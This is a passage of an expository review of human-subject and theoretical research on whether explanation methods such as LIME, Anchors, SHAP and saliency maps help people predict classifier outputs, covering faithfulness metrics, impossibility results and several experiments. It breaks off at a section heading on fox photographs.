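*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this with 200 people recruited online through Prolific. On each trial, people saw a jagged curve with a heatmap over it and predicted whether an AI would assign it to class A or B. The researchers had added a bump to every curve at a random place, pointing up for class A and down for class B. The rest of the curve was random, with peaks and valleys about as large as the bump, so the bump was hard to find without the heatmap.

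This task avoided two common problems with simulation tests. The heatmap stayed on the screen while people answered, but it didn't reveal the answer because it showed where the bump was, not which way it pointed. People also had no prior opinions about which class an abstract curve belonged to, so they couldn't answer by guessing the true label.

One group saw heatmaps centred on the bump. For the other three groups, the researchers shifted the highlighted area sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered the bump. The heatmaps otherwise looked alike, with some noise and blur to make them realistic. Everyone practised on 20 curves, seeing the AI's answer after each guess, and then predicted the class of 20 new curves without feedback. Random guessing would score 50% on average.

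| Overlap with the bump | People | Average accuracy | Standard deviation | People who could state the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 23.7 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17.9 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 13.1 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 12.5 | 2 |

Less accurate heatmaps made people worse at predicting the AI. Compared with full overlap, their accuracy was 14.6 points lower at 70% overlap (95% interval 7.0 to 22.2) and 16.5 points lower at 55% (9.0 to 24.0). Because the researchers assigned people to groups at random, the heatmaps must have caused most of the difference. Unfaithful explanations can therefore lower people's accuracy, as the hypothesis requires.

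The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive. Accuracy was 6.6 points lower at 85%, but the interval runs from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. The true loss could be zero or more than 10 points, the threshold Baer and colleagues used for an important difference. This uncertainty matters because they think real explanation methods could plausibly differ by about as much as these two levels.

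Accuracy fell by only 1.9 points when overlap dropped from 70% to 55%, and the data rule out a loss of 10. Baer and colleagues take this as a sign of a threshold somewhere between 100% and 70%, below which making an explanation worse does no further harm. The results fit a steady decline that reaches the bottom at around 70% just as well. Accuracy fell by similar amounts from 100% to 85% (6.6 points) and from 85% to 70% (8.1 points). At 70% overlap, accuracy was already close to 50%, so it had hardly any room to fall further. If everyone had guessed on all 20 questions, their scores would have had a standard deviation of about 11 points. The standard deviations at 70% and 55% overlap were 13.1 and 12.5, so most people in these two groups were probably doing little better than guessing.

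It is also unclear why a heatmap with 70% overlap was nearly useless, since most of the bump was still inside the highlighted area. Shifted heatmaps may have made the rule too hard to learn during practice, even if people who knew the rule could still have applied it. Each person had the same kind of heatmap in practice and in the test, so the experiment can't separate failing to learn the rule from failing to apply it.

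Even with fully accurate heatmaps, more than half of the participants could not reliably predict the AI. The average score was 69%, but 23 of the 51 participants got at least 80% of the answers right. The other 28 must have averaged 60% or less, and many were close to 50%. As the heatmaps became less accurate, fewer participants scored high, and at 70% and 55% overlap nobody scored above 75%.

Some participants seem to have focused only on the heatmap. When the researchers asked what pattern the AI used, six people in the full-overlap group described the highlighting but not the curve underneath. A heatmap shows people where to look, but they still have to work out what matters there. In this experiment, they had to discover that the direction of the bump decided the class, which was evidently not obvious, though it is simple once you know it.

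People who could predict the AI couldn't always describe its rule, or vice versa. At full overlap, 12 of the 14 people who stated the rule correctly scored at least 80%. But of the 23 people who scored that high, nine described a wrong rule and two gave none. These 11 may have learned to recognise the right shapes without being able to describe them. At 85% overlap, 17 people stated the rule correctly, but only eight of them scored at least 80%.

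People were also poor judges of how much they had understood. At full overlap, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. At 70% and 55% overlap, 40% and 37% still agreed, although hardly anyone in those groups could state the rule. With fully accurate heatmaps, people who gave higher ratings tended to be more accurate (correlations of 0.28 to 0.43 across five questions). With less accurate heatmaps, most of these correlations were close to zero. People's sense of how well they understood the AI was therefore little help in detecting a misleading explanation. This might partly explain why ratings didn't predict accuracy in Hase and Bansal's experiment, but that depends on how faithful their explanations were.

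The experiment had no group without heatmaps, so we can't calculate the gain from an explanation at any level of faithfulness. The bump was hard to find unaided, and if people without heatmaps had scored about 50%, fully accurate heatmaps would have raised scores by about 19 points. Nobody measured that baseline, and we could infer little from it about film reviews, where people start with much more information.

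The study also didn't use a real classifier. The researchers assigned the outputs themselves, so the AI was always right and its rule matched the task's. This let them set faithfulness exactly, but real classifiers make mistakes and use messier rules. They also tested only one kind of explanation and one kind of error. Shifting a highlight sideways is quite unlike what happens when LIME explains "not bad", where it may list both words but the reader still can't tell how they combine.

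### Scoring faithfulness on real classifiers

With a real classifier, nobody knows the correct explanation in advance, so researchers usually test an explanation by deleting the features it marks as important and checking how the output changes. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) compares three such scores. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the classifier's probability when the highlighted words are deleted, so a large drop is good. Sufficiency is the drop when only the highlighted words are kept, so a small drop is good. Infidelity applies to weights instead of highlights and is the average squared difference between the change the weights predict and the actual change, so lower is better.

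These scores can rank two explanations in opposite orders. Suppose a classifier gives the review "Superb, not bad" a 0.9 probability of being positive, and one explanation highlights "not" while another highlights "superb".

| Highlighted word | Probability without it | Comprehensiveness | Probability with only that word | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "not" | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| "superb" | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.0 |

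Judged by comprehensiveness, "not" is the better explanation, because without it the review reads "Superb, bad". Judged by sufficiency, "superb" is better, because that word alone is enough for a positive output. (The numbers are invented, but Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of their three scores can disagree like this.)

Both scores are valid because they test different meanings of a highlighted word. It can mean that the output depends on the word or that the word is enough to produce the output. Shanklin and colleagues argue that faithfulness is an incomplete requirement until someone decides what the explanation should tell people, and that the choice of score should depend on how the explanation will be used. For simulation tests, this suggests choosing a score that matches the question people have to answer. In a counterfactual test that deletes words, for example, comprehensiveness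 or infidelity seems more relevant than sufficiency, though neither would cover edits that add new words.

Deletion scores are also hard to compare between classifiers. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, show this with two tiny models that each add up four features. The first has weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the second has 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. Both give an output of 1 when all the features are present, and in both cases the weights themselves are a perfectly faithful explanation. Now delete the features one at a time, starting with the most important, and average the total drop after each step:

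first model: (0.4 + 0.7 + 0.9 + 1.0) ÷ 4 = 0.75

second model: (0.7 + 0.9 + 1.0 + 1.0) ÷ 4 = 0.90

The second model gets a better score only because it relies mostly on one feature. Real networks can differ much more. On the same set of short reviews, Edin and colleagues found that the best possible score averaged about 0.3 for one network and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be close to perfect for the first and poor for the second. Edin and colleagues propose rescaling each score between the worst and best possible values for that model and input, which changed some of the rankings in their tests.

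The results also depend on what replaces the deleted features. Blanks, grey patches and random noise all produce inputs unlike the training data, so the classifier's output may change as much because the input is unusual as because information is missing. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) tests image explanations with two kinds of replacement for this reason. Deletion scores are still common despite these problems. For instance, *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) scores LIME's explanations of language models by removing or keeping the top 10% to 50% of the words and word fragments.

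The main alternative is to measure how well an explanation overlaps with a region that is known to matter, as in the experiment with shifted heatmaps. This normally requires artificial data, because nobody knows which region matters in real data. It also assumes that the classifier uses the whole region. A network might detect a raised stretch of a curve just from the jump at its edge, and a heatmap that correctly marked only the edge would then get a low score.

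Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, compared the two approaches on trained networks. They created eight artificial datasets, each with two classes of curves, one with a stronger or longer pattern than the other. On seven datasets, explanations overlapped better with the known pattern for the class with the stronger or longer one, but on six of the eight, the deletion score was better for the other class. Within each class, the correlation between overlap and deletion scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.29. A researcher with only deletion scores, as is usual with real data, would have learned very little about whether the explanations marked the right place.

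Even this kind of evidence is scarce for the older simulation studies. Hase and Bansal report no faithfulness scores in their main text. Colin and colleagues scored their saliency maps but found no clear link between the scores and how well people predicted the classifier. A deletion score can't be converted into an overlap percentage, so nobody can tell whether the explanations in those studies were closer to the heatmaps with 100% overlap, which helped some readers a great deal, or to those with 55%, which helped almost no one.

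## Explanations of one prediction and questions about another

Even a perfectly faithful explanation may not help people simulate a classifier. A local explanation describes why the classifier gave its output for one input, but in a simulation test people have to predict its output for a different input. To use the explanation for that, they need to know which parts of it still apply, and most explanations don't include that information.

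This mismatch is probably part of the reason the gains were small. A proof shows that, for one family of methods, the same explanation can fit two models that behave in opposite ways on nearby inputs. In an experiment with fake hotel reviews, explanations of single predictions didn't help people predict or manipulate a classifier, but a list of words that mattered across all reviews made them much better at manipulating it. In a study of photographs, people gained a great deal from explanations designed for the kind of question they had to answer.

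### Sufficient and necessary features

A feature is sufficient for an output if keeping the feature keeps the output the same, however the rest of the input changes. A feature is necessary if changing it alone can change the output. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) classifies Anchors rules, such as the earlier one about "not" and "bad", as local sufficient conditions.

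Such a rule gives a sufficient condition for the output. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) notes that "if x, then y" makes x sufficient for y, while x is necessary only if y never occurs without it. A review without "not" and "bad" can be positive for many other reasons, but people can easily read the rule as a necessary condition too and expect a negative output when the words are missing.

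Feature attributions don't settle either question. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a classifier with two inputs between 0 and 1, whose output is positive whenever 0.45x₁ + 0.1x₂ is at least 0.5. When both inputs are 1, the total is 0.55. LIME and SHAP give x₁ much more importance because its coefficient is larger, but lowering x₂ from 1 to 0.49 brings the total down to 0.499 and flips the output. Both features are necessary for the positive output, and neither is sufficient alone. Someone who saw only the scores would reasonably treat x₂ as minor and would get a question about it wrong.

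Mothilal and colleagues found the same problem in real data. They used programs to search for edits that would flip a classifier's output on 200 cases from each of three tables, the Adult census records and two sets of loan records. On one of the loan tables, German-Credit, changing any one of the three features that LIME or SHAP ranked highest produced fewer than half of the requested flips, and often fewer than 30%. Changing features outside the top three nearly always worked. On German-Credit and Adult, the programs could also find flips almost every time with a top feature held fixed, so that feature's value was not sufficient to guarantee the output either. The other loan table was a partial exception because a single column, the lender's own grade for the loan, dominated the outputs.

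These comparisons exaggerate the problem somewhat. German-Credit has 20 features, and the program could change all 17 outside the top three at once, but only one when it tested a top feature. Also, even if a feature keeps the output stable under most random changes, a program that searches for exceptions will find them.

Still, a simulation test can easily include questions about low-ranked features. For the census records in Hase and Bansal's counterfactual test, a program changed one to three random columns, so a column that LIME had left out was as likely to change as the one LIME ranked first. LIME nevertheless had its largest gain on these records, so the mismatch doesn't always cancel the benefit.

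### A failed question and a successful one

The failed item from the previous section shows how each type of explanation can fail to help people predict the network's output. The edit turned the "bittersweet film" review into "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events", and the network's output changed from positive to negative. People got 7 of 13 answers right after seeing explanations, and no method improved their accuracy.

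LIME gave tiny weights to the replaced words and none to the new ones, so its total suggested that the output would stay positive.

The Anchors rule was that if the review contains "bittersweet", the output is positive. The edited review doesn't contain that word, so the rule doesn't apply and gives no reason to expect either answer. Someone who misread the rule as requiring "bittersweet" for a positive output would have answered "negative" and been right by luck.

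The decision-boundary explanation showed that the network would switch to negative for "A sappy film, simple in link but unique with human events". This looks more promising because both edits replace "bittersweet" and "rich", but it doesn't show whether "teary" affects the network as "sappy" does, or whether the flip depended on the odd phrase "simple in link". A careful reader could even have drawn the wrong conclusion, because the program looks for the flip with the fewest edits, and needing three suggests that the positive output was fairly hard to change.

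The prototype explanation was a review of another film, whose director "handily directs and edits around his screenplay's sappier elements". No word scored high enough to be listed as important for the match. Participants could see that the network had matched the two reviews, but could not tell which changes would end the match.

Explanations did better on the "Pretty much sucks" review, whose output stayed positive after the edit to "Mostly just bothers, but looks a funny moment or two". LIME's positive weights for "funny" and "moment" plus the baseline came to 1.04, and its weight for "sucks" was −0.23. The edited review keeps both positive words and replaces "sucks" with the milder "bothers", so the total should stay well above 0.5. The prototype explanation highlighted "but" and "funny", which also remained after the edit. With these two methods, 5 of 6 answers were right, up from 3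 of 6 without explanations.

That is a difference of two answers, and Hase and Bansal picked both items as illustrations, so they are not evidence of how often explanations succeed. They do suggest that explanations help when the reasons for the original output are also reasons for the new one. This was true of the item that worked, where the edit left the important words in place. In the item that failed, the edit removed the words the explanations were about. Hase and Bansal conclude that better methods need to separate sufficient from necessary factors, and to show which similarities between the explained input and a new one matter for the output.

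The balancing of the test causes another mismatch, which affects Anchors in particular. A rule that holds for 95% of similar inputs is much less reliable when half of the test edits flip the output. Suppose a program makes 10,000 random edits to a review. In 6,000 of them the Anchors word survives, and 5% of these (300) flip the output. In the other 4,000 the word is gone, and 20% (800) flip it. The test draws half its questions from the 1,100 edits that flip the output and half from the 8,900 that don't. Among questions where the word survives, the share of flips is then

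(0.5 × 300 ÷ 1,100) ÷ (0.5 × 300 ÷ 1,100 + 0.5 × 5,700 ÷ 8,900) ≈ 30%

So someone who trusted the rule would be right about 70% of the time instead of 95%. These numbers are invented, but the effect occurs whenever flips are rare among random edits. The drawback of balancing is that the test over-represents the exceptions that an Anchors rule leaves out.

### What can be proved about nearby inputs

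*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that the problem in the two film reviews is general for a broad family of feature attribution methods, including SHAP and integrated gradients. Integrated gradients adds up the model's sensitivity to each feature as the input changes from a neutral one to the real one.

The proof requires the method to be complete and linear. It is complete if the scores for an input add up to the difference between the model's output for that input and a baseline, such as its average output. It is linear if the scores for the sum of two models are the sums of the two models' scores. The proof also requires a rich class of possible models, roughly one that includes models whose output can change direction near the input and compensate elsewhere. Neural networks easily meet this condition.

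An invented example shows the problem with these assumptions. Two classifiers use only an applicant's savings, grouped into five equally common bands, to estimate the probability that the applicant will repay a loan. Each approves an applicant if its estimate is above 0.5.

| Savings band | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
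| Classifier B | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Both classifiers give an applicant in band 4 a probability of 0.8. Because savings is the only feature, a complete method has to give it a score of 0.8 − 0.5 = +0.3 in both cases. If the applicant's savings rise to band 5, classifier A still approves the loan, but classifier B rejects it. If the savings fall to band 3, A rejects the loan and B approves it. The explanation is accurate for both classifiers, but nobody could use it to tell them apart.

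A and B have identical scores, so any rule for predicting from the scores must treat them alike. A reader who predicts "approve" for band 5 with probability p will be right about A with probability p and right about B with probability 1 − p. These add up to 1, as they would for a coin toss. Having more features doesn't help, because when a model adds up separate contributions from each feature, SHAP scores each feature as its contribution for this input minus its average contribution. Bilodeau and colleagues show that rich model classes contain such pairs, so a complete and linear method can do no better than random guessing at revealing how the model behaves when the input changes.

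The argument depends on richness. If the reader knew that each classifier was a straight line, a score of +0.3 for someone one band above the average would mean that the probability rises by 0.3 per band, and the reader could use that to predict every other output.

The theorem describes the worst case, and the networks that people actually train may seldom behave like classifier B. It assumes inputs that vary continuously, unlike the words of a review. It also concerns what people can infer from the scores alone, whereas participants in a simulation test have seen other outputs and know what the words mean. It doesn't cover Anchors or LIME, whose weights and baseline need not add up to the classifier's real output, so it can't by itself explain the results of the 2020 experiment. In the experiments in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, attributions did little better than chance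 on images, but methods that examine only the close surroundings of the input did better on some tables of data.

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) covers more methods than earlier work. It defines an explanation as informative if it rules out some pattern of outputs on other inputs that was possible before. The test starts from everything the reader knows about the model, for example that it is a decision tree. It then compares the trees that remain possible after the reader has seen one output with those that remain after the explanation. If the remaining trees can still produce every pattern of outputs on a random sample of inputs, the explanation was uninformative.

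By this standard, SHAP scores are uninformative about decision trees of unlimited depth, and so are Anchors rules that hold less than 100% of the time. A 95% rule allows exceptions, and in a deep enough tree those exceptions can be the very inputs the reader asks about next. A counterfactual example (an altered input with a different output) is also uninformative about deep trees unless it is the closest one to the original input. The decision-boundary method picks from a random sample, so it may miss the closest one. These results also hold when the reader sees several explanations instead of one.

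Under this strict standard, an uninformative explanation can still raise simulation accuracy. A reader who applies a 95% rule to randomly chosen inputs that meet its conditions will be right 95% of the time, even though it doesn't exclude any particular answer. An informative explanation can also fail to raise accuracy, because it may restrict the model's outputs only in a tiny region around the original input, and the test questions may all fall outside that region.

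The positive results are more useful in practice. Günther and colleagues prove that the same kinds of explanation become informative when the model is simple enough, such as a tree of limited depth or a function whose slope changes slowly. They suggest adding information on how stable the model or the explanation is. This would give readers of LIME weights some idea of how far from the original review the weights still hold.

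Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the more direct method of running the model on the inputs of interest. Checking the output for bands 3 and 5 would distinguish classifier A from classifier B.

### Learning to edit fake hotel reviews

Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021), in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, let people do this. They recruited 173 people on Mechanical Turk to work with classifiers that separate genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. People can tell the difference only about 60% of the time, so guessing the true label helps them little. One classifier was a linear model that adds up a weight for each word, and it was right about 88% of the time. The other was BERT, a pretrained language network, which was right about 90% of the time.

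For each review, participants first guessed the classifier's output. They then had three minutes to edit the review to lower the classifier's confidence in that output, and if possible flip the output, without changing what the review said about the stay. They could replace "My husband and I" with "We", for example, but could not invent rude staff. The output and confidence updated as they typed. On average, they made 7.5 edits per review and saw the classifier's output for about 225 different texts in 90 minutes.

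Participants saw 20 training reviews and 10 test reviews, with one test review after every two training reviews. This order made it easier to remember what they had learned, which some of Hase and Bansal's participants had found difficult. During training, most groups saw highlights on the words that an explanation method rated as important. During the test there were no highlights, but people could still see how the classifier responded to their edits.

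Two groups worked with the linear model, one without explanations and one with highlights based on the model's exact weights. Five groups worked with BERT. One had no explanations, one had LIME, and one had integrated gradients. For the other two, Arora and colleagues trained a linear model to imitate BERT on 13,700 other hotel reviews, where it matched BERT's output 88% of the time. Both saw highlights based on the imitation's weights, and one also saw its global cue words, the 20 words that counted most towards "genuine" and the 20 that counted most towards "fake".

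| Classifier and explanation | Simulation accuracy | Outputs flipped in the test | Confidence reduction in training | Confidence reduction in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, none | 53.1% | 15.0% | 8.0 | 5.9 |
| Linear, exact weights | 54.5% | 16.0% | 21.3 | 8.9 |
| BERT, none | 57.1% | 12.4% | 10.7 | 9.2 |
| BERT, LIME | 56.4% | 7.7% | 10.2 | 6.1 |
| BERT, integrated gradients | 56.6% | 13.6% | 16.5 | 10.4 |
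| BERT, imitation's weights | 60.5% | 21.3% | 22.6 | 14.9 |
| BERT, imitation's weights and cue words | 55.7% | 31.6% | 29.9 | 23.6 |

The confidence reductions are in percentage points. None of the explanations clearly improved simulation accuracy. For the linear model, Arora and colleagues estimate the gain at 2.3 points (95% interval −2.1 to 6.7), after allowing for differences between sets of test reviews. The model's weights are a completely faithful explanation and apply to every review, so the gain cannot be small because the explanation was unfaithful or purely local.

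The accuracy figures may understate what participants had learned by the end. Arora and colleagues combined all 30 guesses because participants always guessed before the highlights appeared, even in training. The figures therefore include the first guesses, made before anyone had seen an explanation. If the benefit grew steadily from zero, the final gain would be about twice the average, and the data for the linear model would be consistent with a final gain of up to about 13 points.

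When editing in the test, people who had seen the cue words reduced BERT's confidence by 23.6 points, compared with 9.2 without explanations. The estimated benefit was 14.3 points (8.7 to 19.9). People who had seen the cue words also flipped more than twice as many outputs, but their simulation accuracy was no better, with an estimated change of −1.7 points (−6.9 to 3.6).

LIME didn't help people edit in either phase. Integrated gradients helped only in training, when the highlights showed people which words to change. The linear model's exact weights also helped much more in training than in the test, where the benefit was 2.9 points. Arora and colleagues describe this benefit as significant, but their interval (−0.2 to 6.0) includes zero, so the evidence is weaker than they suggest.

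The comparison between LIME and the imitation's weights is informative because both groups saw highlighted words in the same reviews. The imitation gives a word the same weight in every review, so a participant who learned that "my" counts towards "fake" could use this in the next review. LIME calculates new weights for each review, so a word can be important in one and irrelevant in another. In the test, people who had trained with the imitation's weights reduced confidence by 14.9 points, compared with 6.1 for those who had trained with LIME. We would expect this if global information carries over better than local information. But neither group differed significantly from the group without explanations, and the clearest benefit came only with the list of cue words.

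### Whether accuracy missed real learning

Arora and colleagues recommend that future studies use editing tasks, which they argue are a finer measure of understanding. People may not grasp how all the words combine to produce an output, but they can learn that a few words make it more or less likely, and an editing task captures this partial understanding.

The arithmetic of a linear model supports part of this argument. Its output depends on a total,

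total = baseline + w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ

with one weight for each word in the review. To predict the output, a person has to judge whether the whole sum is above or below the threshold, which takes some idea of most of the weights. To change the output, it is enough to know two of them. Replacing a word that has a weight of +0.8 with one that has −0.4 lowers the total by about 1.2, whatever the rest of the review contains. Someone who has learned ten words out of thousands can therefore make effective edits and still be close to guessing when predicting the output for a new review.

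So people learned something about BERT that simulation accuracy didn't measure. A gain of zero therefore doesn't show that they learned nothing from an explanation.

But people can also do well at the editing task without understanding the classifier. With live feedback, they can try one word after another and keep whatever works. A list of 40 promising words makes this search much faster, even for someone who doesn't know why the words matter. The group without explanations had the same feedback, so the list must have made the difference. It may have helped by supplying words to try rather than by improving people's ability to predict the effect of an edit. About 18% of the insertions in the test contained a cue word, which is consistent with both possibilities.

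Accuracy is also the more relevant measure for many practical purposes. A loan officer who wants to know when a classifier will go wrong has to predict its outputs for complete applications. Being able to lower the score by changing a word is more useful for finding weaknesses or gaming the system.

A better test of whether people had learned the effects of particular words or had only searched efficiently would show them a review and a specific edit, and ask, without giving feedback, whether the edit will raise or lower the classifier's confidence. Only people who had learned the words' effects should do well. Hase and Bansal's counterfactual test is similar, but it used only local explanations. Until someone runs this test with global cue words, the most likely interpretation is that editing and forward simulation measure different skills, and that people learned enough from the cue words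 for editing, the easier task.

### When the explanation matches the question

If the mismatch lowers accuracy, explanations should help more when they fit the question. In *One Explanation is Not Enough*, Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) designed an explanation that fits their question. Their participants saw a photograph and two copies of it with different parts hidden, and had to choose the copy for which the classifier would be more confident in its original output.

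The explanation, called a structured attention graph, starts from small regions of the photograph that are each enough to produce the classifier's output. The program divides the photograph into 49 patches and searches for minimal sets that keep the classifier's confidence at 90% or more of its original level when the other patches are hidden. For about 80% of the 50,000 photographs in a standard test set, ten patches or fewer were enough. Many photographs have more than one such set. In a picture of a goldfinch, for example, any of three different regions was enough for the classifier to label it "goldfinch" with high confidence.

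If either of two regions is enough for the classifier's prediction, neither is necessary, and hiding one makes little difference. But a saliency map may mark both as important, so a reader asked what happens when one is hidden would expect a large drop in confidence.

The graph shows up to three sufficient sets that overlap as little as possible. Below each set, it shows the classifier's confidence as patches are removed one at a time. Readers can see which patches are enough for the output and how much each patch matters when only certain others are visible. They can also click on one of the two answers to highlight the parts of the graph that overlap with it.

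Sixty students answered ten questions each, first without an explanation and then with one. Twenty of them saw structured attention graphs and got 8.6 answers right on average. The groups with saliency maps averaged 5.3 (Grad-CAM) and 5.4 (I-GOS), when guessing would give 5. The advantage over I-GOS was about 3.2 questions out of ten, give or take 0.9, based on the group sizes and standard deviations. That is 32 percentage points, far more than any gain in the 2020 experiment, but it is the difference between two kinds of explanation, not between having an explanation and having none.

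Forty more students used reduced versions. One group saw the graph but could not click, and did significantly better than the groups with saliency maps but worse than the group with the full version. Another group could click but saw only the sufficient sets at the top of the graph, which Shitole and colleagues compare to Anchors rules. This group also scored significantly lower than the group with the full version. Sufficient conditions alone were therefore less useful than sufficient conditions plus the effect of removing each patch, as one would expect from the distinction between sufficient and necessary features.

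People did little better than chance with the saliency maps, even though the maps were of the same photograph the question was about. Explaining the right input is evidently not enough. A map gives each region a single score, but the question was about combinations of regions. If each copy of the photograph hides half of the brightest area, the map gives little basis for choosing between them.

The close match also makes the result less general. The graph did not include the two copies in each question, so people couldn't look up the answer, but it listed the classifier's confidence for similar combinations of patches, and clicking showed which ones were relevant. Part of the students' task was therefore to compare numbers from the classifier, much as if they had been allowed to query it a few times. They could do this well without learning anything that would help with another photograph,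 which would need a new graph.

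## Differences between tables, text and images

In Hase and Bansal's experiment, LIME raised simulation accuracy by 11.25 points on census records but by only 0.99 points on film reviews, though the measurements are too imprecise to show that LIME works better on tables. If the difference is real, a possible reason is that readers can apply what they learn about one column of a table to every later record, whereas the important words in one review may never come up again. This is plausible, but Hase and Bansal did not test it. The same reasoning suggests that explanations should help least with photographs, yet in a larger experiment saliency maps helped people a great deal on one set of photographs and not at all on another.

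### How often a feature comes back

The Adult census table has about a dozen columns. People studied 16 records with five LIME features each, or 80 entries in total. If LIME had picked columns evenly, each would have appeared about six times. The most influential columns probably appeared more often.

For the film reviews, the same 80 entries cover at most 80 different words, while the 10,662 reviews use many thousands. One review says that the animator Bill Plympton has "actually bothered to construct a real story this time". LIME listed "bothered" (−0.44), "plympton" (−0.08), "actually" (−0.06), "humor" (0.06) and "recognizably" (0.08). Apparently the network treats "bothered" as a strong sign of a negative review, even in a sentence of praise. A reader can use this only if a test review contains "bothered". "Humor" probably comes up more often, but its weight is too small to matter.

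Common words such as "look" and "best" recur across reviews, but LIME's weights for them can change from one review to the next. Fixed weights may not be enough either, since they produced no clear gain in accuracy in Arora and colleagues' experiment.

Photographs have no columns or words to compare from one example to the next. The top left corner may show snow in one picture and a branch in another, so knowing that a location mattered once doesn't help. Readers have to recognise what the highlighted pixels depict and then find the same thing elsewhere in a new picture.

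All this is inferred from how the three types of data are built. Hase and Bansal conclude only that a method that works on one type of data might not work as well on another.

### Whether LIME really did better on tables

LIME's gain was significant on census records and not on reviews. It is tempting to conclude that the two gains differ, but that needs its own test. Dividing each half-width by 1.96 gives standard errors of 4.51 points for the records and 4.89 for the reviews. If the two groups are independent,

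difference = 11.25 − 0.99 = 10.26 points

standard error of the difference = √(4.51² + 4.89²) ≈ 6.65 points

z = 10.26 ÷ 6.65 ≈ 1.5

The p-value is about .12. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −3 to +23 points, so LIME might be far better on tables or slightly worse.

Among the other methods, Anchors and decision-boundary explanations also produced larger gains on census records, but prototypes and Composite produced larger gains on reviews. Averaged over all five methods, the gain was 4.7 points on records and 1.7 on reviews. The difference of about 3 points has an interval of roughly ±6, so these results don't establish whether explanations help more on records than on reviews.

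These figures also combine forward and counterfactual answers. In the counterfactual test, the edited review keeps most of its original words, so it hardly matters how often words recur in other reviews. If recurrence is the reason for LIME's advantage on tabular data, the advantage should be larger in the forward test. We can't check this because the published results split the gains by type of data or by type of test, but not by both.

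A real difference could also have other causes. The census classifier is a small network with two hidden layers of 50 units, while the review classifier processes a whole sentence as a sequence of words, so LIME's weighted sum may fit the census classifier better. People also started at different levels of accuracy, 71% on records and 63% on reviews. They probably have firmer opinions about whether a review is positive than about whether a stranger earns more than $50,000.

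A cleaner experiment would use only the review classifier and vary the test items. Some test reviews would share many highlighted words with the reviews people had studied, and others would share none. If recurrence matters, LIME should help more with the first group.

### Six saliency methods on three sets of photographs

Colin and colleagues recruited 1,150 people on Mechanical Turk for their 2021 experiment. They kept the 723 who passed a practice session, a quiz on the instructions and several questions whose answers were still on the screen. This left about 30 people in each of eight conditions on each of three tasks.

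In each of three rounds, every participant studied five images with the classifier's outputs and then predicted its outputs for seven new images shown without explanations. Unlike Hase and Bansal's participants, they could look back at the five examples while answering.

On each task, one group saw no explanations, and six other groups each saw saliency maps from a different method during the study phase. The simplest method, Saliency, measures how much the output changes when a pixel changes slightly. Gradient × Input multiplies this sensitivity by the pixel's value, and SmoothGrad averages the sensitivity over many noisy copies of the image. Occlusion slides a blank patch over the image and records how the output changes. Grad-CAM uses the network's last convolutional layer, which produces a coarse map. The sixth method was integrated gradients.

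The eighth group saw uninformative heatmaps, which ignore the classifier and mark whatever is visually striking in the image.

Colin and colleagues score each method as a ratio:

usefulness after K examples = accuracy with explanations ÷ accuracy without explanations

The overall score combines the three rounds, after 5, 10 and 15 examples. A score of 1 means the explanations made no difference. The table below also gives the gain in percentage points, calculated from average accuracy over the three rounds. Bold marks scores significantly above the no-explanation baseline.

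| Explanation | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | **1.34 (+20.9)** | 1.10 (+7.4) | 0.90 (−6.3) |
| Occlusion | **1.22 (+13.3)** | 1.10 (+7.4) | 0.92 (−4.5) |
| SmoothGrad | **1.20 (+12.4)** | **1.13 (+9.8)** | 0.93 (−4.4) |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 (+9.5) | **1.11 (+8.3)** | 0.98 (−1.3) |
| Saliency | 1.06 (+4.0) | **1.13 (+9.6)** | 1.00 (+0.1) |
| Gradient × Input | 1.06 (+4.1) | 1.05 (+4.5) | 0.95 (−3.2) |
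| Uninformative heatmap | 0.95 (−3.0) | 1.02 (+1.6) | 0.94 (−3.8) |

Grad-CAM raised accuracy from 62% to 82% on the husky and wolf photographs, where half of the outputs people saw were wrong. This gain was larger than any in Hase and Bansal's experiment, so saliency maps can work well on images. The pixels differ between photographs, but people can always check the background for snow or grass, the feature the classifier relies on. In that respect the task resembles a table with one important column. Whether the classifier's features recur may matter more than whether the data are tables, text or images.

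The second task used leaves from two plant families that people can't tell apart by outline. The classifier seems to rely on fine details such as veins or the leaf's edge. Saliency was among the best methods on this task, although it had been one of the worst on huskies. Colin and colleagues suggest that different methods suit features of different sizes. Grad-CAM's coarse maps clearly show a snowy background but are too blurry to show a vein, and Saliency maps become noisy when the important area is large.

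The third task used photographs of kit foxes and red foxes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. The researchers chose this pair because a standard network often confuses the two species, which let them show equal numbers of correct and incorrect outputs. No method helped, and five of the six groups with saliency maps did slightly worse than the group without them, though the differences between the conditions were not significant.

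The uninformative heatmaps didn't help on any task, so looking at a heatmap doesn't help by itself. Colin and colleagues also suggest that a wrong explanation is worse than none, but the evidence for this is thin, because accuracy fell by only 3 to 4 points on two tasks and rose slightly on the third.

### Why the fox maps failed

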